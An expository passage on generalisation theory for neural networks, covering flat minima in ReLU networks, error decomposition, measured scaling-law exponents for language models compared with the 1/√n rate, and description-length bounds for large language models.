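In this literature, a minimum is stable if gradient descent stays near it after starting nearby. The definition does not involve changing the training data. Suppose the loss near a minimum at 0 is (c/2)h², where c is the curvature. A gradient step with step size η multiplies h by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 15, the factor is −0.5 and gradient descent converges to the minimum. With c = 25, the factor is −1.5 and it diverges. In general, the largest curvature in any direction must be at most 2/η, so gradient descent with a large step size can settle only in flat minima.

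In 2020, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that during full-batch training with step size η, the largest curvature of a network's training loss often rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. They called this the edge of stability. The finding suggested that large steps might explain generalisation by steering training towards flat minima.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, tested this idea for two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss and inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball. For bounded networks that meet the curvature condition, the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), so flatness does imply generalisation. But they proved a worst-case lower bound of order n^(−2/(d+1)), and halving that bound takes 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as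 much in 100. Networks trained to the minimum of a loss with weight decay have a gap of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Flatness fails to prevent overfitting because a ReLU unit is active only on one side of a boundary. A high-dimensional ball has room for exponentially many small caps near its surface, each with few training points. A unit active in only one cap barely affects the curvature of the average loss, so it can have large weights and fit the noise there. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering".

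The effect appeared in a network with 2,048 hidden units trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9, the units were active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was 1.1, roughly equal to the noise variance. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055.

Images do not fill a ball evenly. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) showed in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that the shape of the data matters more than the number of coordinates. If the inputs lie on a few flat pieces of dimension q, the generalization gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2q+4)), regardless of the number of coordinates. For data on a few lines (q = 1), halving this bound takes 64 times as much data.

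Data on the surface of a sphere are the worst case. A flat cut can separate any single point from all the others, so a network with at most n hidden units can fit any labels on n training points by giving each point its own unit. For labels between −1 and 1, the largest curvature of the loss at such a solution is at most 1 + 3/n. With 10,000 examples, the solution meets the condition for every step size up to 1.999, so gradient descent could stay there. Flatness therefore provides no guarantee for such data.

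Liang and colleagues ran experiments with 50 input coordinates and noise of variance 1. For inputs on a sphere, gradient descent fitted the noise, with a mean squared error of 1.02 against the true function. For inputs on a union of 20 lines, the error was 0.07. The team also compared 30,000 MNIST images with the same number of random Gaussian inputs, using the same true function for the labels. The network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on the images it did not fit the noise for tens of thousands of steps.

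## What the 1/√n limit means for networks trained on very large samples

Most of the experiments described so far used fewer than 100,000 training examples. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 10 trillion examples, 1/√n is only about 0.0000003. How close such a network is to the best it can be depends on how much of its error the 1/√n results describe.

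### Four parts of a network's error

Let g be the best possible predictor of any kind, h* the best network in the class, ĥ an empirical risk minimiser and A(S) the network that training returns. Then

F(A(S)) = F(g) + [F(h*) − F(g)] + [F(ĥ) − F(h*)] + [F(A(S)) − F(ĥ)].

- The irreducible error, F(g), comes from randomness in the data. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.
- The approximation error, F(h*) − F(g), is the cost of using a network of limited size.
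- The estimation error, F(ĥ) − F(h*), is the cost of choosing a network by its loss on n examples instead of its population risk.
- The optimisation error, F(A(S)) − F(ĥ), is the effect of stopping somewhere other than at the exact empirical minimum.

The last two add up to the excess risk, and the 1/√n results apply only to them. More data reduces neither the irreducible error nor the approximation error of a network of fixed size.

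The optimisation error can be negative. In the survey where every true answer is 0, ERM can return a guess with a risk of 1/2, while SGD started at 0 stays at the best guess. SGD then has an estimation error of 1/2 and an optimisation error of −1/2. Jiao and colleagues avoid negative values by measuring optimisation error on the training data. They bound the total excess over g by the sum of the approximation error, this optimisation error, and twice the largest difference between empirical and population risk in the class.

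### A bound that shrinks only if the network stays the same size

One of the simplest bounds for networks appears in Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h in the class satisfies

F(h) − Fₛ(h) ≤ M√((C + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Here C is the length of a description of h, in a code chosen before seeing the data. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A network with p parameters, each stored in four bits, has C of about 2.8p. With M = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound comes to:

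| n | One predictor fixed in advance | Network with 1 million parameters | Network with n/20 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.0012 | 1.18 | 0.26 |
| 10⁹ | 0.000039 | 0.037 | 0.26 |
| 10¹³ | 0.00000039 | 0.00037 | 0.26 |

For a network of fixed size, the bound shrinks like 1/√n. If the network grows in proportion to the data, C/n is constant and so is the bound. The last column is the realistic one for language models, because training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

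A better proof could lower the 0.26, but no proof could make the bound shrink for every distribution. In classification, if the VC dimension is n/20, the worst-case excess error of any rule is about 0.17·√(1/20), or 0.04, however large n is. A bound for growing networks can shrink only if it uses some property of the data, or if the trained network has a much shorter description than its parameter count implies.

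### Measured learning curves

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The loss on a token is −ln of the probability that the network gave it, in nats. They fitted the average loss with a scaling law,

loss ≈ c₀ + c₁/pᵃ + c₂/nᵇ,

where p is the number of parameters. The first two terms stand for the irreducible and approximation errors. The third combines estimation and optimisation error, because a single pass over the data does not reach the empirical minimum.

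Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the third term should follow the convergence rate of SGD, which in the worst case is no faster than 1/√n but may reach it. They fitted an exponent b of 0.28, noted that this was far from the theoretical limit of 0.5, and said that future training methods should try to raise the exponent.

A fitting error caused part of the shortfall. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and obtained b = 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The original fit had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the value being minimised so small that the optimiser stopped too early. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also increased the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

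Later fits use other data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a and b are equal and obtains 0.353 for C4, a collection of web text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fits two newer sets of training runs, Farseer (published by other researchers in 2025) and its own SK-Grid.

| Fit | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the term |
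|---|---|---|
| 1/√n, for comparison | 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.285 | 11 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, C4 | 0.353 | 7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 0.31 | 9 times |

Scaling laws for language models do not match the 1/√n rate of learning theory, though they are often said to. Every exponent in the table is well below 1/2, and the estimate of Besiroglu and colleagues is almost seven standard errors below it. The confusion may come from another result in the 2022 paper, which found that on C4 the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grow like the square root of the computing budget. Those exponents of 0.50 describe how to divide the budget between parameters and tokens, not how fast the loss falls.

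The exact value of b is much less certain than the fact that it is below 1/2. It depends partly on the formula. Videau and colleagues found that the standard formula makes systematic errors when a small network trains on a lot of data, or a large one on little. They replaced it with

loss ≈ c₀ + (c₁/pᵃ + c₂/nᵇ)ᵏ.

For the largest held-out SK-Grid runs, this reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%. If the network is so large that only the data limit it, the part of the loss above c₀ falls as n^(−kb). The fitted values give exponents of about 0.16 for Farseer and 0.20 for SK-Grid, which are even further from 1/2.

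These lower exponents come with a lower floor c₀, which drops from 0.45 to 0.03 nats on Farseer. None of the runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off, so it is unclear from the data whether the floor is high and the decline fast, or the floor is low and the decline slow. The new formula also helps little on the original Chinchilla data, where the fitted k is closer to 1.

Very different curves from the same formula can fit the same runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published sets of runs for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When these curves were extended to larger scales, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the original data. The standard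 formula fits well when all the runs are used, but when fitted only to the runs that used less computation, it predicts those that used more poorly, and the errors grow with the difference in computation.

### Why a slower curve does not contradict the theorems

The guarantee of order LB/√n for SGD does not cover networks, because it assumes a convex loss. The bound based on description length does apply to networks, but it starts so high that a curve falling more slowly than 1/√n can stay below it until n is very large.

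For a network with a billion four-bit parameters and a loss with a range of 11 nats, the bound is about 410,000/√n nats, where n is the number of tokens and we ignore the dependence between them. The data term that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted is about 2,085/n^0.366. At 10¹³ tokens, the bound is 0.13 nats and the fitted term is 0.037 nats. The two curves meet only at about 10¹⁷ tokens. Beyond that point, exact ERM would have to improve faster than the fitted curve.

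The lower bounds do not conflict with slow learning either, because they leave room for worse performance when the class is very rich.

Error can fall slowly even without noise, as with Feldman's rare types. Suppose the i-th most common type of example has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, and a learner must see a type once to predict it. After n examples it has probably seen the types with a frequency above about 1/n, roughly the first n^(2/3). The unseen types have a total frequency of order n^(−1/3), so the learner needs eight times as much data to halve its error, much like the language models in the table. This contradicts no theorem, because a class that can label infinitely many types independently has infinite VC dimension.

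Smoothness assumptions can lead to similar exponents. For targets composed of functions of d* variables with smoothness r, Zhang and colleagues report that the best possible excess risk for the logistic loss falls like n^(−r/(d*+r)), up to logarithmic factors, when r is at least 1. The exponent is below 1/2 whenever d* exceeds r, and it is 1/3 for r = 2 and d* = 4. The logistic loss is the two-label version of the loss used to train language models. The formula shows that slow curves are normal, but it can't predict the measured ones because nobody knows r and d* for natural text.

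### Training on each example once

In a single pass, each example is new to the network, so the expected loss on it equals the current network's population risk. The average loss recorded during training is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average population risk of the successive networks. The difference between each recorded loss and the corresponding risk has mean zero given all earlier examples, so the sum of these differences is of order √n, as it would be for independent losses, and the Hoeffding margin still applies.

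The table compares this margin with the error terms that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, for networks with one parameter for every 20 tokens. All values are in nats per token. The margin assumes 95% confidence and a loss with a range of 11 nats. The last row extrapolates beyond the runs used for the fit.

| Tokens | Irreducible error | Approximation error | Estimation and optimisation error | Margin for the recorded loss |
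|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1.82 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.0005 |
| 10¹¹ | 1.82 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |
| 10¹³ | 1.82 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.000005 |

With a billion tokens, the recorded loss is accurate to about 0.0005 nats, yet the network's true loss is one nat above that of the best network of its size. At 10¹³ tokens, this gap, the excess risk, is nearly 8,000 times the margin of error. Training loss that matches test loss therefore shows only that the measurement is accurate, not that the network has learned all it could from the data.

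The generalisation gap depends on the final network's loss on its whole training set, which the recorded losses do not measure. The gap need not be zero after single-pass training, and on specially built problems SGD can even do worse on its training data than on new data. For language models that see their data once or a few times, Finzi and colleagues describe the gap as extremely small compared with the other parts of the error. The limit of order γ + M/√n on provable gaps then matters little in practice.

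*Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (Nguwi and Privault, 2026) gives two bounds on the gap between a network's measured loss and its population risk. If the n examples used to measure the loss are independent of training, the bound is of order 1/√n, whatever the number of inputs. Without independence, it is of order n^(−1/(inputs + outputs)). For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten classes, this factor is still 0.96 at 10¹³ examples. The second bound is weak because it covers every loss function with a given Lipschitz constant at once, including those that fit the sample best.

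### When training repeats the data

From the second pass on, the network has already adjusted to each training example, so the recorded loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the loss on new examples and tends to be lower. In the worst case, a second pass can undo the improvement from the first.

Real training runs often repeat some data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 1.24 over their main collection of web pages. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but that further repetition helped less and less.

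Regularisation becomes important when networks train on the same data many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied training with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power, using 200 million tokens in their main experiments. With the usual settings, adding passes or parameters eventually caused overfitting. The best weight decay was about 30 times the standard value, and larger networks kept improving when regularisation was well tuned.

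This agrees with the trade-off in convex problems, where the best penalty λ is of order 1/√n, so a learner with less data needs a stronger penalty. The convex theory predicts the direction of the effect but not the factor of 30. For linear regression, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* proves that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the data set.

### A bound that uses the variance of the loss

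Finzi and colleagues looked for a bound that stays useful when parameters and tokens grow together. Let q = C/n be the description length per token. The plain bound is M√(q/2). It holds even if the loss on each token varies over its whole range, but the loss of a good language model usually varies much less. A bound that uses the variance can replace M√(q/2) with a term of order σ√q plus a term Mq, where σ measures the typical variation. This bound is tighter when σ is small and q is well below 1/2.

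The true variance is unknown, so the bound uses a substitute computed from the training data. For each token, this substitute compares the actual loss with the average loss if the token were drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities.

Two changes to the network are also necessary. Rounding each parameter to a few bits gives it a short description. Mixing its predictions with a small uniform probability for every token limits the loss, which could otherwise be infinite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, q is about 1/9, and Finzi and colleagues give these approximate values:

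| Part of the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| q times the loss of random guessing (11 nats) | 1.22 |
| Variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| Mixing with uniform probabilities | 0.47 |
| Rounding the parameters | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The first entry would be about 2.6 in the plain bound. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the rounded and mixed network is guaranteed a loss on new data of at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. This guarantee is informative, but it allows a gap between the two losses almost as large as the training loss, while the actual gap is tiny.

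Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it too much. The variation term and the rounding cost both fell as the models grew. But the two largest entries depend only on q, which stays constant if the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter are constant. The total bound then levels off instead of tending to zero.

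The bound keeps shrinking only if a network's description grows more slowly than its training data. Finzi and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that it does. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each token with the current network, and both then train on it. The length of the whole message in nats is the sum of the recorded losses, and afterwards the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Encoding the same data with the finished network would take fewer nats, and the difference is an estimate of how much information the network has absorbed.

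If the recorded loss follows a scaling law with data exponent b, this difference grows like n^(1−b), so q falls like n^(−b). For the Pythia models, the estimate grew roughly like the square root of the number of parameters. It was larger than the simple count of bits in every model tested, and the two curves cross only at around 20 billion parameters.

The largest term for very long training is then √(2q), which comes from mixing in uniform probabilities and falls like n^(−b/2). For b = 0.37, halving this term takes more than 40 times as much data. Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of unbounded losses would remove it and leave a rate of n^(−b). However, the argument starts from the measured scaling law. It shows that a network with such a learning curve has absorbed little information per token, but doesn't explain why the curve has that shape.

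### What counts as an example when tokens are dependent

Hoeffding's inequality and the stability bounds assume independent examples. The tokens in a document are not independent, so n has to be the number of documents, and even this assumes that the documents are not copies or near-copies.

Hoffmann and colleagues' figures for each source imply that Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens came from about 1.1 billion different documents. Chinchilla therefore had 20 tokens per parameter, but more than 60 parameters per document. At four bits per parameter, the plain bound is 0.26·M if n counts tokens and about 9·M, which is useless, if n counts documents. The document bound would fall below M only if the network could be described in less than 0.05 bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues note that researchers have obtained informative bounds for documents, but only by compressing networks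 so severely that they perform badly.

Their own bound can use the number of tokens as the sample size because it concerns a different quantity, the expected loss when every context in the training data stays fixed and only the next token is redrawn. Given the context, the difference between the actual and the expected loss has mean zero, so these differences behave like independent errors even though the tokens are dependent.

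A small gap of this kind does not guarantee good predictions for new documents. Suppose every document is one invented word repeated 1,000 times, and a network has learned to continue only the words in its training data. After the first word, the next token in each training document is certain, so drawing it again gives the same token and the gap is almost zero. The network can still get every token wrong on a new document with a different invented word. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from tokens to whole sequences is not yet understood.

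All these bounds also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If spammers stop using links, and the share of spam among messages without links rises from 10% to 40%, the true error of the two-link filter rises from 0.21 to 0.36. A larger sample of the old traffic would not have helped predict this increase.

A language model changes its own input distribution when it generates text, because each new token becomes part of the context for the next. An early mistake can lead to contexts that human writers would rarely produce. Finzi and colleagues suggest that comparing the quality of generated text with that of natural text may be more relevant than bounding the loss on natural text.
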